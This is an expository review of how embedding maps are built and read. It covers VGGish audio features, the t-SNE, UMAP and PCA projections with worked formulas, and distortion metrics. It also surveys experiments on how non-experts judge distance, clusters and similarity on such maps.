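# Can Non-Experts Read a Map of Learned Representations? Evidence and Interface Design

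## What an embedding map shows and what its positions mean

An embedding map is a two-dimensional picture in which each point stands for one item, such as a sound, an image or a paragraph of text. Items that a machine-learning model represents in similar ways tend to lie close together. To make the map, a trained model, called the feature extractor, turns each item into a long list of numbers, its embedding. A second computation, called the projection, then reduces each embedding to two coordinates. Biologists use these maps to look over thousands of cells at once, scholars use them to browse libraries, and a few designers have shown them to the general public.

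In a picture made with t-SNE or UMAP, the two most popular projection methods, the axes don't represent quantities and the distances aren't to scale, even though the picture resembles the scatter plots and geographical maps that most people already know how to read. Whether non-experts, people with no training in machine learning or data analysis, can make sense of it therefore depends on what the two computations put into it.

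### From a recorded sound to a point

In *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience*, Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2023) describe a map of sounds they built for visitors to a science museum. It is a good example because every stage is known. Suppose a visitor records ten seconds of a barking dog. The recording is a waveform, a series of air pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, the rate the system's feature extractor expects, it holds 160,000 numbers.

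The extractor, a neural network named VGGish, works on a spectrogram, a picture of the sound that shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. *Audio Retrieval with Natural Language Queries* (2021) computes the spectrogram by moving a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps. Each step records the logarithm of the sound's strength in 64 bands of pitch. Ninety-six steps make one patch of 0.96 seconds, a grid of 96 by 64 values. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) warns that this input ignores phase, the timing of the waves relative to one another, so certain distortions could go undetected.

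VGGish grew out of *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2016), in which Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues treated such patches as small images and trained image-recognition networks to predict the labels of YouTube videos from their soundtracks. They used 70 million training videos and 30,871 possible labels, which were assigned by software and ranged from "Trumpet" to "Web Page". To speed up training, they inserted a narrow layer of 128 units just before the output. In VGGish, the 128 values in the corresponding layer are the embedding. None of these values has a name like loudness or roughness. They are whatever helped the network tell one kind of video from another, but they are also useful for other tasks. A classifier that Hershey and colleagues trained on a separate set of sound events reached an average precision of 0.314 with embeddings from their best network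 as input, compared with 0.137 with spectrograms.

A ten-second recording of barking yields about ten embeddings, one for each second. Kawabe and colleagues average them into a single list of 128 numbers for the whole recording. Averaging discards the order of the sounds, so a bark followed by a siren comes out nearly the same as a siren followed by a bark.

The last stage is the projection. The museum system uses a t-SNE map computed in advance from 5,000 sounds, which the researchers drew at random from a public collection. For a new recording, the software compares its 128 numbers with those of the 5,000 sounds and searches for a position near the most similar ones, while the old points stay where they are. The bark's position therefore depends on the reference sounds as well as the bark itself, and would be different with another set of 5,000.

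"Similar" on an embedding map means similar by the model's measure, so which sounds appear similar also depends on the extractor. VGGish was trained on all kinds of YouTube soundtracks, and MERT, another audio model, on 160,000 hours of music. There is no reason to expect the two to give a bark the same neighbours, or to expect either to match a human listener's judgement. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio Is Embedding Dependant* (2024) found that Fréchet Audio Distance, a score computed from audio embeddings, matches listeners' judgements better with some extractors than with others.

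### Two senses of "feature map"

Kawabe and colleagues call their picture a feature map, a term that usually has an older meaning in image recognition research. There, a convolutional network, the standard type for images, slides a small filter across its input and records how strongly the filter responds at each place. The resulting grid of activations is the feature map. It represents a single item, and its two dimensions are those of the input (height and width for a photograph, time and pitch for a spectrogram). An embedding map shows many items, and its positions do not correspond to places within any of them.

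Both can appear in one study. *Acoustic scene classification using convolutional neural network and multiple-width frequency-delta data augmentation* (2016) reduces each activation grid from successive stages of a network to its largest value and plots the resulting lists with t-SNE, one point per recording. The scenes were mixed together after the first two stages and formed reasonable groups after the fourth. The grids are the network's internal workings, but the question of how lay readers interpret position, distance and grouping concerns the t-SNE plot.

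The word "embedding" can also mislead. Specialists in projection often use it for the two-dimensional result, as in the title of the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025). In the museum example, however, the embedding is the list of 128 numbers, and the two coordinates come later.

### How t-SNE places the points

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced the method. It converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities and the distances on the map into probabilities by a different rule, then moves the points on the map until the two sets match as closely as possible. It does not try to reproduce the original distances on the map.

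The first step gives each item a set of neighbour probabilities. For item $i$, imagine drawing one other item at random, with chances that fall off with distance along a bell curve (a Gaussian kernel) centred on $i$. The chance of drawing $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve.

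If item A lies at distances 1, 2 and 4 from B, C and D, and the width is 1, the three exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.0003. Dividing each by their sum gives neighbour probabilities of about 0.82 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.0005 for D. If D moves out to distance 8, its probability drops to about 0.00000000000002, while B and C stay at 0.82 and 0.18. D is now twice as far from A in the original data, but A's contribution to the input for the rest of the computation has hardly changed. The layout method therefore has almost no basis for making the gap between A and D very large rather than large, and a reader can learn correspondingly little from that gap.

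In practice, the width differs from item to item. The user picks a number called the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, which works as a smooth count of neighbours. It is defined as $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of an item's neighbour probabilities in bits. For A above, it is 1.6 because B counts almost fully and C only a little. The software then adjusts each item's width $\sigma_i$ until every item has the chosen perplexity. This makes the curve narrower in dense regions than in sparse ones.

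A sound unlike anything else in the collection gets a very wide curve, so it still ends up with its quota of neighbours. The method then reinforces this effect by averaging the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ items. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this form so that even an outlier has a definite influence on the layout. As a result, the map places an outlier beside other items even if none of them resemble it.

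On the map itself a different curve applies. With $y_i$ as the position of item $i$ on the page, the map probabilities are

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in the name, and its tails fall off far more slowly than a Gaussian's. The heavier tail compensates for the lack of room on a flat page, where only three points can all be equally far from one another, compared with eleven in ten dimensions. If the map kept short distances exact, it would have too little area left for the items at middling distances. In the older version of the method, the many small attractions between these items pulled everything together in the centre. The heavier tail lets middling distances stretch. In the example, B is 4.5 times as likely as C to be a neighbour of A. If B is at distance 1 from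 A on the map, a Gaussian of width 1 gives that ratio with C at distance 2, while the t-distribution gives it with C at 2.8. This stretching creates part of the white space on a t-SNE map.

The final step measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and moves the points to make it small:

$$C = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

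Each pair counts in proportion to $p_{ij}$, so the divergence penalizes separating true neighbours more than placing dissimilar items close together. For A's three probabilities alone, the divergence is about 3.3 if the map puts B so far away that its share falls from 0.82 to 0.01, but only about 0.35 if the map puts D so close that its share rises from 0.0005 to 0.30. The heavy-tailed curve offsets this difference somewhat by adding a strong repulsion between dissimilar items that lie close together on the map.

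The software starts with the points at random positions in a tiny cloud, then repeats these pushes and pulls, 1,000 times in the original experiments. Different runs can end in different arrangements. Van der Maaten and Hinton list this as a weakness of their method, though they found that the quality of the results varied little between runs.

### Principal component analysis and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older and easier to explain. Its first axis is the direction in which the data vary most, and its second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. Each coordinate on the map is a weighted sum of the original variables, and anyone can look up the weights. The earliest such picture that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows measurements of 48 turtle shells, so a reader can trace its axes back to lengths measured with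 a ruler.

PCA's advantage is smaller for learned representations. The axes of a PCA map of VGGish embeddings are weighted sums of 128 unnamed activations, which tell a layperson nothing. Two axes may also capture very little of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, and the first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance. The PCA map was a blur, but on the t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same paragraphs, topics such as video games and mathematics formed recognisable clusters (groups of points closer together than their surroundings). Designers who want the public to see groups therefore have good reason to choose t-SNE or UMAP, even though the axes of those maps have no meaning.

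McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced UMAP, which has the same aim as t-SNE but calculates the map differently. It first links every item to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. The closest neighbour always gets 1, and the software scales the other weights so that they all add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 3$, the distances 1, 2 and 4 from the example above become weights of 1, 0.48 and 0.11. If D is at distance 8 instead, the weights become 1, 0.57 and 0.02. UMAP then lays out this network on the page by pulling linked items together and pushing items in general apart. De Bodt and colleagues explain that its attraction is stronger than that of t-SNE, which makes clusters look tighter and more sharply separated. The same data can therefore look more or less clumped depending on the software.

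### Measuring distortion

Distortion is any difference between how close points are on the map and how close their original embeddings are. Any flat map of 128-dimensional data has some distortion. Two common metrics, trustworthiness and continuity, each measure one of the two kinds of error described above.

Trustworthiness asks whether the neighbours that a reader sees are real. For each item, take its $k$ nearest points on the map and pick out the intruders, those that are not among its $k$ nearest by embedding. Each intruder adds a penalty that depends on how far down the true ranking it belongs:

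$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \left( r(i,j) - k \right)$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of intruders around item $i$, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the true neighbours of $i$. A score of 1 means no intruders. Continuity has the same formula with map and embedding swapped, so it penalises true neighbours missing from an item's surroundings on the map.

With the four items A to D and $k = 1$, the factor in front of the sum is one eighth. Suppose B is A's true nearest neighbour, but the map places D nearest to A and B second. It gets every other item's nearest neighbour right. D's true rank is third, so the penalty is 2 and trustworthiness is 0.75. B's rank on the map is second, so the penalty is 1 and continuity is 0.875.

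De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that remain its neighbours on the map, and the correlation between original and drawn distances over all pairs. t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, had the highest correlations. Whether a reader can rely more on a map's close neighbours or on its overall distances therefore depends on the method. Nobody knows the best score possible for a given dataset, so it is often unclear whether a map is good enough. A single average also hides differences in quality between regions of a map.

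### What a reader may infer

On a t-SNE or UMAP map, one kind of reading has good support and several tempting ones do not.

- Near neighbours are probably similar by the model's measure. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits and labelled each one by its nearest neighbour. This went wrong for 5.13% of the digits when they used only the two map coordinates, and for 5.75% when they used all 784 pixel values. Their map of faces illustrates the qualification. It split the ten photographs of some people into two groups, usually because the head had turned or the person had put on glasses. By pixel values those photographs really were different.
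- The axes have no meaning. The fit depends only on distances between points, so one can rotate or mirror the whole map without making it better or worse. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving out tick marks and axis labels for this reason. Some museum visitors still believed that the axes of the sound map meant something.
- Absolute position is no guide either. If loud sounds happen to sit at the top of one map, that is a fact about that map, and another run may put them at the bottom left.
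- The size of a cluster does not show how varied its members are. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This follows from the adjustable width of the curve, which expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones.
- Gaps between clusters may mean nothing. Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 brought this out, while lower settings made the three look equidistant. With 200 points in each cluster, no setting they tried gave a good picture.

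A cluster on the map may not exist in the original data, so it needs checking. Wattenberg and colleagues generated 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 showed dramatic clumps. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can also show structure in noise, which they compare to people finding constellations among the stars.

Misreading the gaps between clusters has had consequences outside research. De Bodt and colleagues note that on maps of human genomes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, so the map exaggerates how separate the groups are. According to Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), people have circulated one UMAP figure online as supposed proof of "genetic racial groups". Trained researchers also misread these maps, often enough that most of the warnings above come from papers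 written for them.

### Three levels of understanding

To say that someone "understands" an embedding map can mean at least three things, and a person may have one without the others.

The first level is knowing what position means. The software puts items close together when the model represents them as similar, and the axes don't measure anything. A museum guide can explain this in a sentence, and it is enough for browsing, such as looking near a sound on the map for others like it.

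The second is knowing why two particular items are close. Suppose a door slam lands next to a drum hit. The cause might be the sudden onset, the low pitch, the silence that follows, or some regularity in YouTube labels that no listener would think of. The map does not show the cause, and a layperson could not work it out from the 128 numbers. De Bodt and colleagues give "Why is this outlier so far away?" as an example of a common question about such pictures that takes a separate analysis to answer. An interface can help by letting people play the sounds, showing their spectrograms, or marking which parts of the input mattered, but these aids differ a good deal in what they explain.

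The third level is knowing where the map is unreliable. A person at this level would doubt the position of a sound unlike the others, since the map has to place it somewhere, and would not conclude from a wide gap that two groups have little in common. The map shows hardly any sign of these problems because a misplaced point looks like any other. Software can help reveal them, for example by colouring each point according to how many of its nearest neighbours in the original representation are also near it on the map. This requires more computation and gives readers another thing to learn, and those who have not reached the first level will have no use for it.

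## Laboratory experiments on how viewers read distance and grouping

Someone who sees an embedding map without any explanation has to guess what position means. Designers count on viewers guessing that points drawn closer together stand for more similar items. Displays of document collections relied on this distance-similarity assumption for years before a group of geographers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested it. In 1970, Waldo Tobler had proposed a similar principle for real places as the first law of geography, that near things are more related than distant ones. The Santa Barbara group wanted to know whether people also believe this of pictures that use space only to arrange information.

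### Two experiments with dots

*Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations* (Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments. "Spatialization" is the geographers' word for a picture that lays out non-spatial information as if it were a landscape. In the first experiment, 44 students from an undergraduate geography class looked at black dots on a screen 1.8 metres wide. The researchers told them that each dot stood for a document, such as a news story or a journal article. Three dots were labelled A, 1 and 2, and the students had to compare the similarity of A and 1 with that of A and 2. The researchers didn't tell them how to judge similarity, and even the practice questions, one of which used pictures of a dog, a cat and a tiger, gave no hint that distance might matter.

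The researchers recoded the answers to a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 5 means the two pairs seem equally similar. A lower rating means A and 1 seem more similar, and a higher rating means A and 2 do.

Four of the ten displays put one pair closer together than the other, and the students rated the closer pair as more similar on all four. The preference could be mild. On one display, A was much nearer to 1 than to 2, but the mean rating was 4.0, one point from neutral.

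On the other six displays the two pairs were equally far apart, so a viewer who judged by distance alone would have answered 5 every time. The mean was close to 5 on three of them. On another, A and 1 lay side by side while A and 2 lay one above the other, and the mean was 4.4. Montello and colleagues attribute this to the vertical illusion, the tendency to see a vertical line as longer than a horizontal line of the same length. The illusion would make document 2 look farther from A, and so less similar to it. Rotating a t-SNE map by 90 degrees does not affect its fit, but because of this illusion it may slightly change which items a viewer considers most alike.

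The second experiment had 48 new students and 16 displays, five of which varied only distance. In those five, the gap between A and 2 was 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 times the gap between A and 1, and the mean ratings were 4.9, 4.4, 3.7, 3.3 and 3.4. Judged similarity changed almost linearly with distance up to a ratio of 2.5, then levelled off. Montello and colleagues suggest that the students either did not notice the last increase or no longer cared about it. Only one display shows the levelling-off. If it is real, it matters little on a t-SNE map, where the difference between a wide gap and a very wide one carries hardly any information.

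To see how consistently each student used distance, the researchers computed the correlation $r$ between that student's ratings and the distance ratios. They averaged the correlations across students by way of Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

and converted the mean $z$ back into a correlation. The result was .43 in the first experiment and .70 in the second. The difference probably has more to do with the displays than with the students. The .70 comes from the five displays that varied distance alone, while the .43 covers all ten displays of the first experiment, including those on which clusters and the vertical illusion interfered.

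Students can disagree a lot even when their correlations average .70. Fisher's transformation gives extra weight to very consistent people, so correlations of .9 and .1 average to .66 instead of .50. Only 37 of the 48 students had a positive correlation. Two rated all five displays as neutral, and nine had correlations of zero or below. Nearly a quarter of the students showed no sign of the distance-similarity assumption, though some of that must be chance because each person gave only five ratings.

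Display size also mattered. Half of the 48 students saw the large screen from 2.7 metres away, where it filled about 37 degrees of their field of view. The other half saw an image 0.6 metres wide from 1.6 metres away, where it filled about 20 degrees. The mean correlation was .83 for the large display and .52 for the small one. Montello and colleagues could not tell whether physical width or the share of the visual field was responsible. A phone 7 centimetres wide, held 30 centimetres from the eyes, fills about 13 degrees. If the share of the visual field was responsible, people may read distance on a phone even less consistently than the students did on the small display.

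### When a cluster or a line overrides distance

In seven displays in the second experiment, two of the three labelled dots were inside a cluster. In one of these, dot A was much closer to dot 1 than to dot 2, but only dot 2 was in A's cluster. The mean rating was 6.4, so the students judged the more distant pair to be more similar. They did the same on every display where A shared a cluster with only one of the other two dots, even when the cluster was fairly sparse. In the first experiment, where the distances were equal, a shared cluster had moved the mean to 6.7.

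This is the grouping effect, in which people tend to judge two points as similar because they seem to belong to one cluster or line, whatever the distance between them. The standard deviation around the mean of 6.4 was 2.3, so a good many students still sided with the nearer dot or stayed neutral.

Lines had a similar effect once they were long enough. Four displays kept both distances equal and placed extra dots between A and one of its partners. The mean was 4.9 with one extra dot and 5.1 with two, neither different from neutral. It fell to 3.8 with three dots and 3.4 with four, in favour of the pair joined by the dots. Five dots in a row, counting the two ends, were apparently enough for the students to see a line. Four extra dots had about as much influence as making the other pair three times as far apart.

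The students probably didn't just misjudge the distances, because the best-known illusion of this kind works in the opposite direction. A gap with dots in it looks longer than an empty gap of the same length, so a viewer who judged by apparent distance should have found the clustered pair less similar. Montello and colleagues conclude that people can see two points as further apart and still believe that they are more alike. On their account, viewers notice the cluster and then treat it as a category.

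The students were partly aware of doing this. When they rated afterwards, from 1 to 5, how much they had considered various factors, they averaged 3.3 for clusters and 2.9 for distance. Those who reported paying more attention to clusters also rated the clustered pair higher, with a correlation of .57. Self-reports about distance were less closely related to the ratings, with a correlation of .16.

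Display size made no clear difference to the grouping effect. Ratings differed between the small and large screens for only one of the 11 displays that tested clusters and lines, which could easily happen by chance. Viewers also made less use of distance on the small screen. Together, these results suggest that viewers rely more heavily on clusters when a map is smaller.

### What the ratings measure

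The researchers told the students that there were no right or wrong answers. This was true because they had arranged the dots to vary distance and grouping, and there was no document text to check the answers against. An earlier description of the project mentions displays computed from Reuters news stories, but there too the students judged only the dots. The ratings therefore show what viewers assume about a map, but not how often that assumption would lead to a correct conclusion about real data. Measuring that requires a map with known contents.

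The students also knew from the question that the display had something to do with similarity, and they had almost nothing except position to judge it by. A museum visitor who looks at a map of sounds without such a prompt might suppose that high points are high-pitched, or that the left side is older than the right. The students could not have reported such ideas on the rating scale. The experiments therefore show which spatial cue people use once they know that the picture is about similarity, but not how many people would think of similarity on their own.

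All 92 participants were students from geography classes, with an average age of about 21. They probably knew little about machine learning, so they count as non-experts for most purposes. But geography courses are likely to cover Tobler's law, and some students may have been applying what they had learned in class. The researchers asked about training in cartography and geographic information systems, but the published correlations are broken down by gender (which made no difference), not by training.

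### Links, regions and colour

Many displays show more than dots. *The First Law of Cognitive Geography* (Fabrikant, Ruocco and colleagues, 2002) describes how the 44 students in the first experiment responded to two other kinds of picture. When lines linked some of the dots into a network, the students gave the links priority over straight-line distance. When borders divided the screen into regions that stood for topics, sharing a region also changed judgments based on distance, though less strongly than links did.

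The distance between two points in a network can be measured as the straight line between them, the length of the route along the links, or the number of stops on the way. The Santa Barbara group published an experiment in 2004 that compared these measures in flat networks. Fabrikant, Maggi and Montello repeated it in *3D Network Spatialization* (2014) with three-dimensional networks that viewers could rotate. In both studies people judged similarity mostly by the length of the route. The number of stops mattered more in three dimensions than in two. When a longer route had fewer stops, the two cues tended to cancel out, and the rating was near 5.

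The 2014 experiment also partly answers the worry about geography students. Its 28 participants were 29 years old on average, half had no connection to a university, and 19 had less than a year of training in geographic information systems, cartography or graphic design. They still treated documents as more similar when the route between them was shorter. But the study held straight-line distance constant, so it cannot confirm the results for plain dots, which are the closest match to an embedding map.

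Some software draws embedding maps in three dimensions to lose less information. Fabrikant and her co-authors had also tested three-dimensional displays of plain dots, and found the same pattern as on flat displays: viewers relied on distance unless clusters or lines appeared. However, the viewers differed considerably more than they had on flat displays. The researchers' explanation is that rotating the picture changes the distance between two points on the screen, and not everyone turns it to the angle that shows the distance properly. Glasses that gave a true impression of depth did not significantly change how people judged the networks.

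The network experiments also varied the width, hue and darkness of the links. Montello and colleagues mention colour and line thickness as examples of features unrelated to position that can change how people interpret a display. Designers of embedding maps often colour the points by category or computed cluster, and viewers very likely take a shared colour as a sign of similarity.

Regions matter for a similar reason, because a designer may want to outline and label the clusters. *The Distance-Similarity Metaphor in Region-Display Spatializations* (Fabrikant, Montello and Mark, 2006) uses the example of a treemap, a picture made of nested boxes, of the Open Directory Project, a large catalogue of websites compiled by people. Two websites can lie side by side with a border between them, so that their position suggests they are alike while the border suggests they are not. The 2002 result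 suggests that viewers would give the border some weight, so an outline around a doubtful cluster could make it more convincing than the data justify.

### Asking for distance and asking for similarity

If people can see two points as far apart and still judge them similar, asking different groups for each judgment should separate the two. In 2003, Montello and colleagues were finishing an experiment that took this approach. One group rated similarity, as before. A second estimated the distance between the points without being told which kind of distance to use, and a third estimated straight-line distance.

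*The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008) reports that the two kinds of distance instruction made no significant difference in displays of points, networks or regions. People who hear "distance" think of a straight line. But the study also concludes that how distance relates to similarity is less obvious to viewers than designers commonly assume.

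These two findings are consistent. Viewers who follow the links when they judge similarity in a network do not seem to have an unusual idea of distance, since people who look at the same kind of display and are asked only about "distance" give the straight-line answer. It is less certain that viewers will infer similarity from distance. Some do not, as may have been true of nearly a quarter of the students in the 2003 experiment, and others prefer to use a link or a cluster when one is available.

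The practical lesson is to tell viewers the rule, for example with "sounds that the computer finds similar are close together", because they may not infer it by themselves. However, this wording doesn't make clear how to judge similarity when a near point lies outside the cluster and a far one lies inside it, and "close together" could describe either the near pair or the whole cluster.

### Judgments of meaning and of appearance

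The dots in the Santa Barbara experiments had no visible content, but most interfaces for the public let people see or hear the items. Casasanto (2008) tested whether nearness still affects similarity judgments when people can see the content, using words and pictures whose positions on the screen were unrelated to it. Participants rated pairs from 1 (not at all similar) to 9 (very similar). Each pair appeared at different distances for different participants, so the items themselves could not explain any effect of distance.

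In the first experiment, 27 people rated pairs of abstract nouns, such as "grief" and "justice", for similarity in meaning. In the second, 33 people rated pairs of unfamiliar faces for similarity in appearance. The two experiments gave opposite results, so Casasanto ran a third with 80 people and drawings of everyday objects. Half rated the drawings for similarity in function, and half rated the same drawings for similarity in appearance.

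| What people judged | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns, meaning | 3.80 | 3.33 | 3.28 |
| Objects, function | 6.15 | – | 5.97 |
| Objects, appearance | 5.12 | – | 5.28 |
| Faces, appearance | 3.87 | 4.01 | 4.18 |

Placing items closer together made people judge words as more similar in meaning and objects as more similar in function, but faces and objects as less similar in appearance. The third experiment used the same drawings for both kinds of judgment, so the reversal must come from the kind of judgment rather than from the difference between words and pictures. Casasanto had not predicted the reversal, but the third experiment reproduced it, so the lack of a prediction is not a reason for caution.

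Casasanto's explanation has two parts. First, similar things tend to be found near each other, as flowers of the same species often are. People learn this regularity and rely on it when they have little else to judge by, as when they compare "grief" with "justice". Second, when people can see what they are comparing, they judge by what they see, and nearness helps them notice small differences. This second part fits the procedure less well, because the first face disappeared half a second before the second appeared, so nobody could compare them directly.

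All of these effects are small. The largest, for the nouns, is about half a point on a nine-point scale. In the Santa Barbara experiments, the mean differed by 1.6 points between equal distances and distances in a ratio of 2.5. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that position influences people strongly when it is the only information they have and only weakly when they can examine the items.

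On an embedding map, the distance-similarity assumption should therefore be strongest where the points are bare dots. Once a map shows a photograph at each point, viewers can compare neighbours directly, and they may notice differences between adjacent photographs that they would have missed if the two were farther apart. Someone who finds that neighbours "don't look alike" may still have understood the map, because the model may have placed them together for a reason that is not visible in the pictures. It is harder to say how the results apply to sounds, because Casasanto tested only things that people could see.

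The kind of similarity people look for can also depend on the rule they are given. Casasanto describes an older experiment by Robert Goldstone in which people arranged versions of the letter A on a screen so that similar ones were close together. People relied on visual details when judging whether two letters were the same, but attended to more abstract features when arranging them. A visitor who is told that nearness means similarity may likewise look for a shared meaning, such as "both are animals", when the model has responded to something closer to texture or rhythm.

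### Clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps

The grouping effect needs a dense patch of points against a sparser background, which t-SNE and UMAP readily produce. On a map of sounds, for example, a dog bark at the edge of a cluster of barks might be one centimetre from a door slam just outside the cluster and three centimetres from another bark on the far side. If viewers behave like the students in Santa Barbara, most will take the two barks to be the more similar pair, even without labels.

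They may well be right. If the cluster also exists among the embeddings, the model probably does represent the two barks as more similar than the bark and the slam, and a viewer who measured distances on the map would do worse than one who relied on the cluster. Whether the grouping effect misleads viewers therefore depends on whether the clusters are real.

Viewers will therefore probably mistake the groups for real categories when t-SNE draws clumps in random noise or splits one person's photographs into two groups. This prediction comes from experiments with a few dozen dots on a plain screen, and a map of several thousand points may look different enough to weaken the effect.

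Switching from UMAP to t-SNE for its looser clusters is unlikely to help much, since the students also grouped dots that formed only a sparse cluster. It looks more promising to draw lines from a selected point to its nearest neighbours among the original embeddings, which the software already has. People gave links priority over distance in every network experiment that compared the two, so a line across a gap might persuade viewers that the gap means little. This still needs testing, because none of the Santa Barbara experiments tested links against clusters.

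## Experiments with real t-SNE and UMAP maps

Unlike the dots in the Santa Barbara experiments, a real projection is made from original data, so researchers can check viewers' judgments against that data. Few studies have done this with people outside the field. More studies ask people which of several maps they prefer, but preference is a poor guide to comprehension because a misleading map can be more attractive than a faithful one.

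### Matching a map to a moving view of the data

The chapter *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* in Jayani Lakshika's doctoral thesis tests comprehension more directly. Lakshika recruited 127 paid participants through the website Prolific. On each trial, they saw a static map beside a tour, an animation of flat views of a dataset from different directions. They decided whether both showed the same data and reported how confident they were.

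A tour shows the data as a sequence of gradually changing linear projections, like the shadow of an object turning slowly in front of a lamp. The coordinates of each view are weighted sums of the original variables, as in PCA. Two clusters may overlap in one view and separate in the next, but a clear gap in any view is also a gap in the data. The tour is therefore a reasonable standard for judging the map, although it takes longer to watch and can look cluttered.

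Each dataset was artificial and had four variables and three clusters, with different shapes (such as a spiral, a cube and a cone) and different numbers of points. Two clusters were close together and the third was farther away. Lakshika made five versions of each dataset by multiplying the distances between the cluster centres by 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1 or 1.1. The clusters overlapped heavily at 0.1 and were clearly separated at 1.1.

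Five projection methods produced the maps, all with default settings. t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE concentrate on local relationships, while TriMAP and PaCMAP are designed to keep more of the overall arrangement.

Each person completed 20 trials. In 15 of them the map and the tour showed the same data, and each method appeared three times, once at each of three separations. Four trials paired a map with a tour of another dataset, so that nobody could do well by always answering "same". The remaining trial was an attention check with simple round clusters. Nobody saw the same dataset twice. The analysis covers only the 15 matching trials, which gives 1,905 judgments.

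### How separation affected recognition

One would expect clusters that are farther apart to be easier to recognise. To test this, Lakshika needed a measure of separation that takes the spread of the clusters into account, and used the between-within ratio:

$$\text{BW} = \frac{\sum_{i} n_i \, d(\bar{x}_i, \bar{x})}{\sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in C_i} d(x_j, \bar{x}_i)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of points in cluster $C_i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is its centre, $\bar{x}$ is the centre of the whole dataset, and $d$ is distance. Suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 2 on a line and another has points at 8 and 10. Each cluster centre is 4 from the overall centre and each point is 1 from its cluster centre, so the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If the second cluster moves to 18 and 20, the ratio rises to 9. Lakshika then rescaled the ratios so that the lowest in the experiment became 0 and the highest 1.

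Some people answer "same" more readily than others, whatever they see. A mixed-effects model allows for this by estimating a personal tendency for each participant alongside the effects that all participants share:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \mu_m + \beta_m d_i + \gamma_j$$

$P$ is the probability that person $j$ correctly answers "same" for dataset $i$ mapped with method $m$. $\mu_m$ is the method's baseline, $d_i$ is the separation of the clusters, and $\gamma_j$ is the person's own tendency. The slope $\beta_m$ is the result of interest, and it is positive if people recognised the data more often when the clusters were farther apart.

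| Method | Slope for BW ratio | 95% confidence interval | p | Slope for smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | +1.15 | 0.19 to 2.11 | 0.02 | +0.59 |
| PaCMAP | +0.51 | −0.43 to 1.45 | 0.29 | +0.22 |
| TriMAP | +0.03 | −0.92 to 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| PHATE | −0.92 | −1.97 to 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.35 |
| t-SNE | −2.61 | −3.83 to −1.40 | <0.001 | −0.78 |

From the least to the most separated data, the odds of a correct answer rose about threefold with UMAP and fell by a factor of nearly 14 with t-SNE. If half the viewers answered correctly at the lowest separation, 76% would do so at the highest with UMAP and 7% with t-SNE. The changes for the other three methods were not statistically significant.

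The last column gives slopes from a second model, in which separation is the smallest distance between points in different clusters (rescaled and then exponentiated). These slopes are in different units but have the same signs, and again only those for UMAP and t-SNE were significant.

### A cluster that t-SNE split in two

One dataset consisted of a curved band, a hemisphere and a triangular pyramid. When the clusters were far apart, the tour clearly showed three groups. The UMAP map also showed three, though with odd shapes. The t-SNE map showed the groups closer together and split one in two, so a viewer who counted four groups there and three in the tour had good reason to answer "different".

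Lakshika offers this as an illustration of the general pattern, since only three or four people judged each map of this dataset. A dataset made of a curvy cylinder, a cube and a blunted cone gave a different result. When the clusters were close together, 67% of viewers matched the t-SNE map to the tour and none matched the UMAP map. When the clusters were far apart, 60% matched the UMAP map. Each figure comes from three to six judgments, which is too few to rank the methods for that dataset but enough to suggest that the shape of the data matters.

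The negative slope for t-SNE is probably partly due to its weak response to wide gaps. As the clusters move farther apart, the gap widens in the tour but the map changes little, so the two displays look less alike.

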